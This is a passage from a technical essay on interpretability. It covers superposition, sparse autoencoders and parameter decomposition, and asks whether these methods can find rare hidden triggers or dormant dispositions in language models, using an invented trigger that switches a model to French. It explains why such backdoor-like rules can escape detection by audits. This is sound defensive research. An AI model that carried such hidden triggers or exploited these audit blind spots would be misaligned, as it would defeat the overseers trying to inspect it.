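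A memorised example may even be unusually easy to spot. In another comment, Chris Olah examined a network with 512 hidden units trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each training image, he looked for the direction along which its activation vector stood out most from those of all the other images. A few images, mostly strange-looking digits, stood out almost 100 times as much as typical ones. Olah was tempted to conclude that the network had memorised them, but called the evidence far from conclusive. A strange digit might produce unusual activations even in a network that had memorised nothing.

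Olah's method also requires the analyst to have the image, because it ranks the examples in a collection by how much they stand out and can't find a special case that the collection lacks. He warned that superposition could make other special cases much harder to detect.

### From toy networks to language models

Dropping a rare feature and storing it with heavy overlap have very different consequences for someone searching for a disposition, so it matters which is more common in language models. Among the toy-model studies, Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence because they compared their networks directly with language models.

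Their toy networks in strong superposition stored nearly every feature, but not equally well. The most frequent features had small overlaps, whose squares averaged about 1/m in a layer of width m. This group could include roughly m²/2 features, or about 8 million for a width of 4,096. Rarer features had larger overlaps on average. Guo and colleagues also found that rarer features occupied less of the space. This supports the claim that rarer features share space more heavily, at least when thousands of features are stored in the same layer.

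Frequent features had longer directions than rare ones in the networks of Liu and colleagues, but shorter directions in the networks of Guo and colleagues that stored every feature. Only Liu and colleagues used a training rule that pushes every direction towards length 1. Direction length therefore looks like a poor guide to a feature's rarity in other networks.

To compare the toy networks with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that produces the model's output. They examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The models represented far more tokens than they had dimensions, and the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size also fell nearly in inverse proportion to the width,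 as in the toy networks with strong superposition.

This is good evidence that language models use superposition for their vocabulary. But the 1/m pattern is little evidence of how training arranges the directions, because randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Tokens are also an easy case. They form a fixed list that anyone can read, and each token, unlike a disposition, has its own row in the output matrix whether or not training makes much use of it.

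The formula for the width at which a network stores every feature also doesn't establish whether language models are wide enough to do so. With 10 million features, E log(n/E) is about 610 if 50 are active at once and about 5,000 if 500 are. Many language models have widths of a few thousand, so they could be above or below the threshold, which also depends on an unknown constant and on how unequal the feature frequencies are. Shi and colleagues point out that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so nobody can count how many are active.

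The sharp division between stored and dropped features may not carry over to language models. Guo and colleagues found that it persists only up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, the lengths of the directions changed gradually with rank, so there was no clear line between the two groups. Liu and colleagues measured an ε close to 1 for tokens. If the more abstract features of language have a steeper distribution, a language model may store many of them weakly, in a state that the pentagon experiment doesn't show.

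Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. They suspected that the neat geometric shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model, but were more confident that superposition itself would generalise. They also noted that language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the researchers themselves, whom they presumed to come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. Models can evidently store information that rare, so the frequency at which the fifth feature disappeared from a two-dimensional layer cannot be used to predict when a language model would drop a trigger.

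The toy networks also receive each feature as a separate number in the input and only have to compress and reconstruct those numbers. A language model has to detect a trigger from tokens before it can store the fact that the trigger is present. The experiments with rare features reproduce only the storage step.

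## Dispositions as conditional computations spread over shared weights

A disposition involves more than storing a feature. To answer in French after a trigger, a model has to recognise the trigger, carry that signal to the layers that choose the output, and produce French, though only the recognition step has to be rare.

As an invented example, suppose that a model answers in French whenever someone asks it about tax in verse. One prompt in 100 is about tax and one in 100 is in verse, independently of each other, so the trigger occurs on one prompt in 10,000. One prompt in ten calls for French anyway. Let t be 1 if the prompt is about tax and v be 1 if it is in verse, and let both be 0 otherwise. A single neuron can recognise the combination by computing

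ReLU(t + v − 1)

which is 1 when both features are present and 0 in every other case. An ordinary tax question activates the feature for tax, and a poem about spring activates the feature for verse, but the neuron's output stays at zero.

The neuron may add its output to the direction that the model already uses for "answer in French". Later layers then have no direction for "tax in verse", only the French feature, which is active on a tenth of all prompts and in this case is active for an unusual reason. Alternatively, the model could keep a separate direction for the trigger and convert it into the "answer in French" direction near the last layer. A rare feature then exists at every layer in between, and the earlier calculations about sharing dimensions apply to those layers.

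The model regularly uses most of the components behind a disposition for other purposes, as with the Gaperon trigger. The only part specific to the disposition may be a few weights that connect common features to one another, so at most one part of a disposition is a rare feature. This also matters for control, because removing the French direction would stop the trigger from switching the model to French but would also stop the model from answering French speakers.

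### Many small circuits on shared neurons

A neuron that does something on one prompt in 10,000 is mostly idle, so a network could gain by using it for other computations. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing each value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were rarely active, individual neurons came to serve several of them. A shared neuron also sends signals to the wrong outputs, but a final ReLU removes the negative ones, much as it does when features share storage. The researchers hypothesised that real networks noisily simulate much larger networks in which few neurons are active at once.

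*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) presents a layer that computes the conjunction of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. As Shi and colleagues describe it, each neuron sums a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are. To find out whether two particular features are both present, one averages the neurons that read both.

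Suppose a layer has a million neurons and 10,000 input features, and each neuron has a 1% chance of reading any given feature. About 100 neurons then read both features of any given pair. If only one of the two is active, along with an unrelated third feature, on average one of those 100 neurons responds because it also reads the third feature, and the readout is 0.01 instead of 0. The layer computes about 50 million conjunctions, one for each pair of features, and each neuron takes part in nearly 5,000 of them.

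The error in this construction depends on how many features are active at once, so a conjunction that occurs once in a billion inputs is as readable as any other. However, the guarantees apply to very large networks, and the hidden factors can be enormous. One width formula contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

Similar ideas work for whole circuits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes toy models that have more circuits than neurons and use only some of the circuits on any one input. Each idle circuit adds a little noise, but the total stays small because the noise from different circuits is uncorrelated. One model fits 64 circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with a single circuit active at a time.

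Hänni and colleagues also found that suitable random layers make every pairwise conjunction readable, even without training. An analyst who trains a probe for "tax in verse" could therefore succeed on a model that never learned to treat such prompts differently. The probe's success is evidence of a disposition only if the same probe does worse on a comparable model that lacks the disposition, or if changing the signal it reads changes the model's behaviour.

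### Computing takes more room than storing

A network must be wider to compute features than to store them, even when the features share neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds on this difference in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. As in compressed sensing, the width needed to store d′ on/off features grows only as log d′ if the number of features active at once is fixed. But a network design that can compute any assignment of d′ conjunctions to d′ outputs needs a width of at least order √(d′ log d′), assuming a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. They also constructed a network that comes close to this minimum when at most two inputs are active.

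The lower bound comes from counting the d′! ways to assign the conjunctions to the outputs. Each assignment is a different function, and the weights have to specify which one the network computes. For a million conjunctions, this takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or one square matrix about 1,500 wide. The storage needed per conjunction grows only logarithmically with the number of conjunctions, and log₂ of a million is about 20.

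Hänni and colleagues' layer can be narrower because it always computes the same complete set of pairs, so its weights don't have to specify a choice. A disposition does involve a choice, since the combination of tax and verse could just as well lead to German or to nothing unusual. Each arbitrary rule in the example takes about 18 bits to specify, whether it operates every day or never.

This bound doesn't prevent a model from having a single rare disposition, because a model with billions of weights has room for one more rule. Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to whole families of functions and that a particular function may need much less capacity. Rules that follow a common pattern can also share capacity. But the bound limits how many arbitrary rules fit. A layer of width m can store exponentially many sparse features, whereas a network of that width and fixed depth has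 room for only about m²/log m arbitrary conjunctions. A model's capacity to store rare features is therefore not evidence that it contains equally many rare dispositions.

### Whether training finds these circuits

The constructions use weights that researchers chose by hand, and training may not find anything similar. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 features. The network achieved a lower loss than it would have by computing 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignoring the rest. This looked like computation in superposition, but they called it "compressed computation" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than true computation in superposition should.

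Their caution was justified. Shi and colleagues recount a 2026 follow-up by Bhagat and colleagues, who traced the advantage to the fixed random matrix that fed the features into the network. The matrix mixed the features slightly, which added a linear component to the task, and removing the mixing eliminated the advantage. Bhagat and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not fully explain the mechanism.

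Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, also in 2026, then trained a network on the task without mixing. When trained on squared error, it again computed half the functions and dropped the others. When trained on higher powers of the error, which penalise large mistakes more, it spread the error almost evenly over all 100. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

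That intervention is good evidence that a network can learn to compute with shared neurons. Squared error was enough to produce shared storage in the earlier toy models, but it didn't produce shared computation here. So evidence that language models store features in superposition doesn't by itself show that they compute conditional rules that way too. Language models train on yet another loss, and these experiments don't show which solution it tends to produce.

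### Connections that serve no function

An analyst who could read the rule about tax in verse from the weights would not need to find the trigger first. Given a list of feature directions, the analyst can calculate how strongly any feature in one layer feeds into any feature in the next, but many of these connections are meaningless.

Suppose a network only has to pass on, unchanged, features A and B from the two-number layer at the beginning. Because their directions overlap, reading the weights along them gives a connection of strength 0.6 from A to B, although the two features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

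Researchers first trained a network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. They then trained a second copy from a different random start. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, 128 features in 16 dimensions had to influence one another according to a random pattern. The useful connections and interference weights then overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The same overlap appears in a small language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

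Olah and colleagues removed each connection and counted it as real if its removal raised the average loss by more than 0.0001. This test can miss connections that matter only on rare inputs. If the connection behind tax in verse lowers the loss by 1 on each input that contains the trigger, and one input in 10,000 contains it, the connection's average contribution is 0.0001, which is at the cut-off. If the trigger occurs once in a million inputs, the contribution is 100 times smaller than the cut-off. A lower cut-off would help in that case, but not if the trigger is absent from the analyst's sample, because the measured contribution is then zero, the same as for a connection that does nothing.

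Testing every connection would also take a great deal of computation, since 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections between them. Olah and colleagues therefore compared four indicators that take less computation. One is the size of the weight, which doesn't separate interference from other connections when their sizes overlap. The other three are the connection's average effect, a version of that average that counts effects on strongly active features more, and how often the connection has an effect. These three depend on the data and would tend to classify a rarely used connection as interference.

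Comparing two training runs looks more promising for rare triggers. A connection that training reinforced should appear in both runs, even if nothing in the analyst's sample activates it. But in the toy networks, the features were numbered the same way in both copies, so they were already matched. With language models, the analyst would have to train a second model on the same data, find the features in both models, and match them. Finding the features usually requires examples that activate them.

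Olah and colleagues describe this work as preliminary and express low confidence in it. They think safety research can probably ignore most interference weights, but add that this "warrants serious scrutiny". Interference weights do affect what a model computes, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model makes a mistake. Some triggers could therefore result from accidental overlap that training never rewarded, and comparing two runs would miss them.

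### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves into components, so it doesn't need a list of features. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the first such method Braun and colleagues developed, is designed to find simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. The researchers describe components as steps in the network's algorithm rather than representations of properties of the input. That description fits a disposition better than the usual notion of a feature does.

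On a toy network that stored 40 features in ten dimensions, the method found components whose directions matched the true ones almost perfectly, although they were about 6% too short. Standard matrix factorisations could have found at most ten components. But each component can be as large as the whole network, which makes the method impractical beyond toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a successor that needs less computation. It uses smaller pieces called subcomponents, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents matter on each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends this approach to small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

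The 2026 version works on a small but complete language model with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split its weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were in use, and about 205 were needed at each token. Their method requires the network to keep working when any combination of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents is partly or wholly removed, including combinations that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible.

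The result meets this requirement only in part. The damage is moderate after 20 optimisation steps, but the output is drastically different after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect complete robustness, because an optimiser can always remove just the idle circuits whose noise would have cancelled the noise from the others. Even with random removals, the model performs only as well as the original did after about 27% of its training. That figure reflects average performance, so we can't tell from it whether a behaviour on one input in 10,000 has survived.

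Olah and colleagues question whether weights add up in this way. If two features share a dimension as opposites and the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough, but adding a separate component for each feature would give 4. One could call the shared weight a single component, but this becomes less natural when features overlap only partly.

For an unknown trigger, the main problem is what happens to weights that the data never use. In the toy model of superposition, the correct component for each feature is that feature's own column of the weight matrix. If feature 5 never occurs in the data, its column is always multiplied by zero. The components must still add up to the full matrix, so they must include this column. The original method penalises complexity only in components that are active on the current input. The penalty is therefore lowest when the column is in a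 component that is never active, and that component can also hold all the other unused columns without increasing the penalty.

The 2026 method keeps an explicit remainder for weights that the subcomponents don't reproduce, and treats it as unimportant by definition. A penalty keeps the remainder small, which pushes unused weights into the subcomponents, but the data don't determine how to divide them. In the tax example, prompts about tax and prompts in verse both reach the neuron, but its output stays at zero unless a prompt has both features. Removing the neuron's weights therefore changes nothing on ordinary prompts, and the method would mark them as unimportant. The optimiser doesn't prevent this, because it varies which weights to remove and not the content of the prompts.

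A dormant disposition could be present in the decomposition without being separated from other unused weights. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as in use if its average importance exceeds one in a million, so one that matters fully at one token in a million, and not at all elsewhere, would not count. Nearly 29,000 subcomponents fall below this threshold. Most are probably spare capacity, since the number in use hardly changed when the researchers varied the total. A low average is therefore weak evidence that any particular subcomponent holds a dormant disposition.

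An analyst who has the model's original training data has a better chance of finding a rare trigger. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their decomposition on about 13 billion tokens of text like the model's training data. A trigger that appeared at one token in a million would occur about 13,000 times in a sample that size, so the method would have examples to learn from even if the analyst didn't know what to look for.

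## Recovering rare features from activations by dictionary learning

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn from a model's activations instead of its weights, and researchers have applied them to much larger models than parameter decomposition has reached so far. An SAE trains without labels, so the directions it learns, called its dictionary, depend on its training loss. This loss is averaged over tokens, so a feature that is active on few tokens contributes little to it.

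### The training objective

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic had released in March of that year. With x̂ standing for the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector x, training minimises the average over tokens of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)|dᵢ|

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty on the latents' strengths fᵢ(x), which keeps most of them at zero on any one token. The penalty includes the length |dᵢ| of each latent's direction because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. An encoder computes each strength by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adding a constant and applying a ReLU.

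To see what a latent is worth, take a feature that is active on a share p of tokens, always at strength s, in a direction at right angles to those of all other features. Without a latent for it, the squared error is s² on each of those tokens. A latent with a direction of length 1 does best to report s − λ/2, slightly less than the true strength, because of the penalty. It then lowers the loss by (s − λ/2)² whenever the feature is active, which averages out over all tokens to

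p(s − λ/2)²

The frequency p affects only the size of this gain. An SAE with unlimited latents and unlimited data would include any feature stronger than λ/2, however rare. A real SAE has a limited number of latents, so it represents the features with the largest gains. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analysed a simplified case in which all features are equally strong, and an SAE with N latents does best by representing the N most frequent ones. They also assumed that the features are at right angles, so this preference for frequent features would exist even in a model without superposition.

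A rare feature can make up for its rarity with strength. If λ is small, representing a feature that is ten times as strong reduces the loss by about 100 times as much per occurrence. But the SAE objective has no equivalent of the importance Iᵢ in the toy model, because it doesn't measure how a feature affects the model's output. A trigger that changes everything the model writes afterwards therefore gets no more weight than an equally strong and equally frequent feature that later layers ignore.

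### How long a list a rare feature needs

The number of latents needed to reach a one-in-a-million feature depends on how steeply feature frequencies fall with rank. Suppose the most common feature is active on a tenth of tokens and the feature of rank i has frequency 0.1/iᵃ. A dictionary that learns features in order of frequency, one per latent, then needs (0.1/p)^(1/a) latents to reach a feature of frequency p.

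| Exponent a | Latents needed to reach one in a million | Latents needed to reach one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.6 million | 46 billion |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 1.5 | 2,150 | 215,000 |

An exponent of 1 gives Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies. If frequencies fall more steeply, the target feature is easier to reach because fewer features are more common than it. Nobody knows the true exponent for a language model's features, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. The results also hold only if training wastes no latents.

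Actual training favours frequent features less strictly than this. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, created ten groups of 80 features, with group frequencies that followed Zipf's law, and trained an SAE with only 80 latents. Each group's share of the latents was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group gets about 38 latents and the rarest, a tenth as frequent, gets one or two. Allocating latents strictly by frequency would have given all 80 to the most common group.

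Even with free latents, an SAE may not learn a rare feature in the training time available. A feature helps update its latent's direction only on tokens where it is active. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average learning signal for an isolated feature is therefore proportional to its frequency. Under plain gradient descent, an error in the direction of a one-in-a-million feature takes 10,000 times as long to shrink as the same error for a one-in-100 feature. Most SAE training uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the typical size of recent ones. In a simplified analysis of Adam, the rarer feature still takes longer by a factor of at least the square root of the frequency ratio, or 100 in this example.

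### Tests with known answers

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers test SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features. The full-size test in SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common feature is active on 40% of samples and the rarest on about one in 2,000. Vafaii and colleagues gave each SAE 16,384 latents, one per feature, and trained it on about 200 million samples.

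They scored the rarest quarter of the features separately, using F1, a measure that is 1 if a latent is active exactly when its feature is and falls with every miss and false alarm. They also tried modified training recipes for three standard types of SAE, with changes such as reviving latents that had stopped activating, or preventing them from stopping, and lowering the learning rate towards the end of training.

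| Type of SAE | F1 on the rarest quarter, standard recipe | F1 on the rarest quarter, modified recipe |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 0.85 |

With the standard recipe, about half of the JumpReLU latents, roughly 8,100, were never active on a million test samples. The modified recipe reduced the number of inactive latents to 367. The features, their overlaps and the number of samples stayed the same, so much of the failure on rare features came from the SAE training recipe.

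BeFOND, the method Vafaii and colleagues propose, scored 0.95. It makes two changes. First, it computes the strengths over many small steps, weakening a latent if an overlapping latent already accounts for the same part of the activation. Second, it rescales the updates to cancel the effect of frequency. Under idealised conditions, including an accurate estimate of how often the latents are active, errors then shrink at the same rate for common and rare features. After 1,000 updates, BeFOND outperformed two versions with ordinary updates that had trained for 100,000.

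Rare features were not always harder. Matching Pursuit, an older method that selects latents one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before selecting the next, scored higher on the rarest quarter of features (0.82) than on all features (0.78). But even a feature active on one sample in 2,000 occurs about 100,000 times in 200 million samples. The benchmark therefore tests whether an SAE handles unequal frequencies, and provides little evidence about features with only a few dozen examples.

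### Whether two training runs agree

Without a list of true features, researchers can at least check whether a second SAE, trained from a different random start, finds the same directions. Song and colleagues did this for the language model Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and SAEs with 16,384 latents each. They paired each latent with its best match in another run and measured the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical. The average cosine was 0.51 for latents active between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens. It rose steadily with frequency and reached 0.96 for the few latents active more than about 27,000 times per million tokens.

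These rarest latents would have been active only about 50 to 1,200 times in the training set. Their agreement between runs varied widely, so some were stable and others probably depended on the random start. An analyst who finds a latent that seems to represent a rare trigger should therefore check whether it reappears in a second run before drawing conclusions.

Low agreement between runs doesn't prove that a latent is wrong. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 known features, the latents matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95. Agreement between runs was only 0.77, because several latents were good matches for the same feature and different runs ended up with different ones.

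### Failure without rarity

SAEs can also fail when every feature is common. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) placed 256 features in 64 dimensions. Most were active on one sample in 32, or about 8,000 times each in the training set. An SAE counted as successful if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.95. None of 200 training runs succeeded, and only 0.42% of the features across those runs had such a latent. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method also failed.

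The SAEs nevertheless reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the proportion of latents that were active was 10 to 28 times the proportion of features that were active. An analyst who looked only at reconstruction error would have thought the SAEs were excellent.

In this data, about eight of the 256 features are active at once. For k active features out of n, compressed sensing requires a width of about k log(n/k), which is about 28 here and well below the 64 dimensions available. A single linear readout needs a width of nearly k², which is 64 ignoring logarithmic factors. These expressions leave out constants, but they suggest that a search for the sparsest explanation might recover features that a one-step encoder can't. Vafaii and colleagues prove a related limit. If feature directions overlap, then in almost every case no encoder that computes each latent from one weighted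 sum can give the exact probability that the feature is present.

Plascencia used the oldest and simplest type of SAE, with the objective given above. In an easier test by Song and colleagues, with 16 features in eight dimensions, this type reached an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with the true directions. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero, reached 0.97. The 200 failures are strong evidence that a good reconstruction is not a reliable sign that an SAE has found the true features, but they are weaker evidence about what newer SAEs can recover.

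### Absorption

The sparsity penalty can also lead an SAE to divide the activations differently from how the model does. David Chanin and colleagues described one such effect in 2024 and named it absorption. In their example, as Plascencia recounts it, an SAE has one latent for dogs and another for animals other than dogs. The dog latent has absorbed part of the general animal feature.

Suppose feature A is general, feature B is active only when A is, and their directions a and b are orthogonal unit vectors. When both are active at strength 1, the activation is a + b. Two latents, one for each feature, reconstruct it with a total strength of 2, at a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along the diagonal between a and b reconstructs it with a strength of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. The SAE therefore reduces the penalty by about 0.59λ per occurrence if it uses the diagonal latent and switches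 off the latent for A whenever B is present. The encoder can do this by subtracting the signal for B from the signal for A. The two directions do not need to overlap for this to happen, so absorption would also occur in a model without superposition.

Absorption could be quite misleading for a conditional feature. Suppose the invented model that answers in French whenever someone asks about tax in verse has one direction for "about tax" and another for "tax in verse". An analyst who looked through examples for the tax latent would find invoices and questions about deductions, but no poems. A separate latent would be active on exactly the triggered prompts, but its direction would be 45 degrees away from the model's own direction for the trigger. Removing this latent would also remove the information that the prompt is about tax.

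The same could happen to the latent for "answer in French". A sensible way to look for strange triggers is to collect every prompt on which this latent is active and pick out those that give no ordinary reason to answer in French. A trigger can be easier to find this way when the SAE has not learned it. If the SAE has absorbed the triggered cases into a separate latent, the search would miss them. If the trigger is too rare to get its own latent, the French latent stays active on triggered prompts, and the search can succeed if the sample contains such a prompt.

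Evidence on how often absorption occurs is mixed. Plascencia reviews other studies with known feature hierarchies, in which ordinary SAEs absorbed general features and Matryoshka SAEs reduced the problem. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activations using only the first part of its list of latents, then a longer part, and so on, which encourages the early latents to cover a general feature completely. No latent in Plascencia's own runs met the strict definition of a merger of two features, even when half of all features were active only alongside a partner. But almost no latents in those runs matched true features at all, so the result is weak evidence about SAEs that work better.

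### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measured how frequency affects coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that was in use at the time. They trained three SAEs on a middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Many latents in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was 2% in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million active latents.

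To find out whether a concept had its own latent, the researchers gave the model a short prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five most active latents on the last token, had the model describe what each one responded to, and asked a person to judge whether any description singled out the concept. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data.

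In all four categories, common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't, and larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. A concept consistently had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. For the largest dictionary, this threshold was a little under one in 12 million. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion living latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

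Claude 3 Sonnet knew many things for which the SAEs had no latent. It could list all the London boroughs, but "Scaling Monosemanticity" found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Information without its own latent can still be represented by a combination of others, as when "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. Similarly, a combination of ordinary latents could reveal a disposition that has no latent of its own, though an analyst would have to know which combination to look for.

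Because the rule counts tokens, it matters how long a feature stays active. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a request about tax in verse, and conversations are 1,000 tokens long. If the feature for the trigger is active on only one token in that conversation, its frequency is one in 10 million, and recovering it requires a dictionary of about 10 million living latents. If it stays active throughout the conversation, its frequency is one in 10,000, and a much smaller dictionary may be enough. A lasting state, such as one representing that the model is answering in French because of the trigger, would therefore be easier to find than a brief recognition of the trigger.

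Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the result was due to a concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the SAEs' training data. They trained the SAEs on a mixture of text much like the model's training data, so a concept rare in one was rare in the other. A rare concept might have no latent because the model represents it weakly or because the SAE saw too few examples of it.

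The researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, and the modified recipes later did so on SynthSAEBench, though on a far smaller scale. In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues reported results for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with lists of up to 524,288 latents. When they classified text using the single best latent, BatchTopK's accuracy rose only from 76.7% to 77.3% as its list became 32 times as long, while BeFOND's rose from 77.1% to 78.9%. Vafaii and colleagues did not score rare concepts separately in this test. Such scores would also need a baseline, because a high score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the model's features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

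### Dark matter and its rival explanation

Olah and Adam Jermyn suggested in *The dark matter of neural networks?* (2024) that most features may be too rare to resolve. A model's activations may contain an extraordinary number of very rare features that don't appear in any SAE, much as most of the matter in the universe is invisible to telescopes.

An SAE can reconstruct most of the activity in a layer while missing almost all of the features. Suppose there are 100 million features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, from one in ten down to one in a billion. The 100,000 most common features are only 0.1% of the total, but they account for about 64% of all feature activations. A dictionary containing only those features would have a reasonably low reconstruction error, even though it omitted the other 99.9%.

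The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training tokens. If each feature must appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the number of tokens must grow in proportion to the number of latents, as Templeton and colleagues note, so the computation grows with the square of the number of latents. Lowering the threshold from one in 12 million to one in a billion would take about 83 times as many living latents and roughly 7,000 times as much computation.

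Michaud and colleagues suggest another reason why larger dictionaries may find few new features. Some features could have more than one dimension. The time of day, for example, might be represented as a position on a circle. A few latents can reconstruct the circle, but adding more lets each one cover a smaller arc, which lowers the loss slightly. If these improvements shrink slowly enough, a sparse autoencoder lowers its loss more by using extra latents to divide up a common circle than by using them to represent a new, rare feature.

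Suppose the error on a multidimensional feature falls as n^(−β) when n latents represent it, and the frequencies of all features fall as i^(−(1+α)) with rank i. If β is smaller than α, the share of latents that represent new features tends towards zero as the dictionary grows. Michaud and colleagues simulated this with α = 0.5, letting only the most common feature absorb many latents and making every other feature one-dimensional. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Equating the gain from one more latent on the common feature with the gain from one more feature gives about the same number if β is 0.1.

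It is unclear whether real SAEs behave like this. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes and found that some could use thousands of latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as real features probably vary in strength, adding latents soon stopped helping and the SAEs did not tile the shape. The researchers say they don't know which case is realistic.

The Claude 3 Sonnet result is consistent with both explanations. If every feature has one dimension, the threshold frequency falls as N^(−(1+α)), so the observed 1/N means that α is close to zero. If common features take up most of the latents, the threshold falls as N^(−(1+β)), and the same observation means that β is close to zero. The dark matter argument implies that rare features can be recovered only with much longer lists and much more data, whereas the rival explanation implies that an SAE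 designed for curved features could make better use of the latents it already has.

### Overlap or too few examples?

Finding a direction from few examples is difficult even without superposition. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, while everything else varies around a known average with a total variance of 100, none of it along the feature's direction. An analyst with perfect labels could average the activations on which the feature is active and subtract the known average. With 50 occurrences, the remaining variance is 2, and the estimate's cosine with the true direction is about 0.58. With 1,000 occurrences, the cosine is 0.95. An SAE that has already accounted for the common features has less variation to average out and may need fewer examples, but it must group those examples without labels.

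Vafaii and colleagues measured how superposition itself hinders recovery by placing the same 16,384 synthetic features, with unchanged frequencies, in layers of different widths. When they reduced the width from 768 to 256, the average cosine between learned and true directions fell from 0.73 to 0.49 for BatchTopK and from 0.74 to 0.56 for JumpReLU. It fell only from 0.71 to 0.68 for Matching Pursuit, so the loss depends heavily on the method. A wider layer didn't always help, since BatchTopK did worse at a width of 1,536 than at 768. The SAEs had 4,096 latents each, and the scores cover only the features they found, which are probably the more common ones.

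A better readout can't make up for poorly learned directions. Vafaii and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's learned directions but replaced its encoder with a more thorough search. The SAE still fell short because training had not found the right directions. For a rare feature, overlap and scarcity probably make each other worse. Other features whose directions overlap with the rare feature's are often active without it, and there may be too few examples of the rare feature to tell its signal from theirs.

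### Making a rare feature common

An analyst can't change how much features overlap but can make a rare feature more common in the training data, as Muhamed and colleagues did by training an SAE further on text from a chosen subject. A concept that appears in one in a million tokens of general text may appear in one in 1,000 tokens of specialised text. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet holds for such text, the SAE needs about 1,000 live latents to have one for that concept, instead of about a million. The SAE becomes less useful for other subjects, but that hardly matters to an analyst looking for one kind of behaviour.

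Muhamed and colleagues also replaced the ordinary average of the loss with a tilted one, (1/t) log(average of e^(t × loss)). For positive t, this gives more weight to inputs that the SAE reconstructs poorly. A rare feature that leaves a large error therefore has more influence on training than its frequency alone would give it, but a weak feature leaves a small error and gains little from the tilt.

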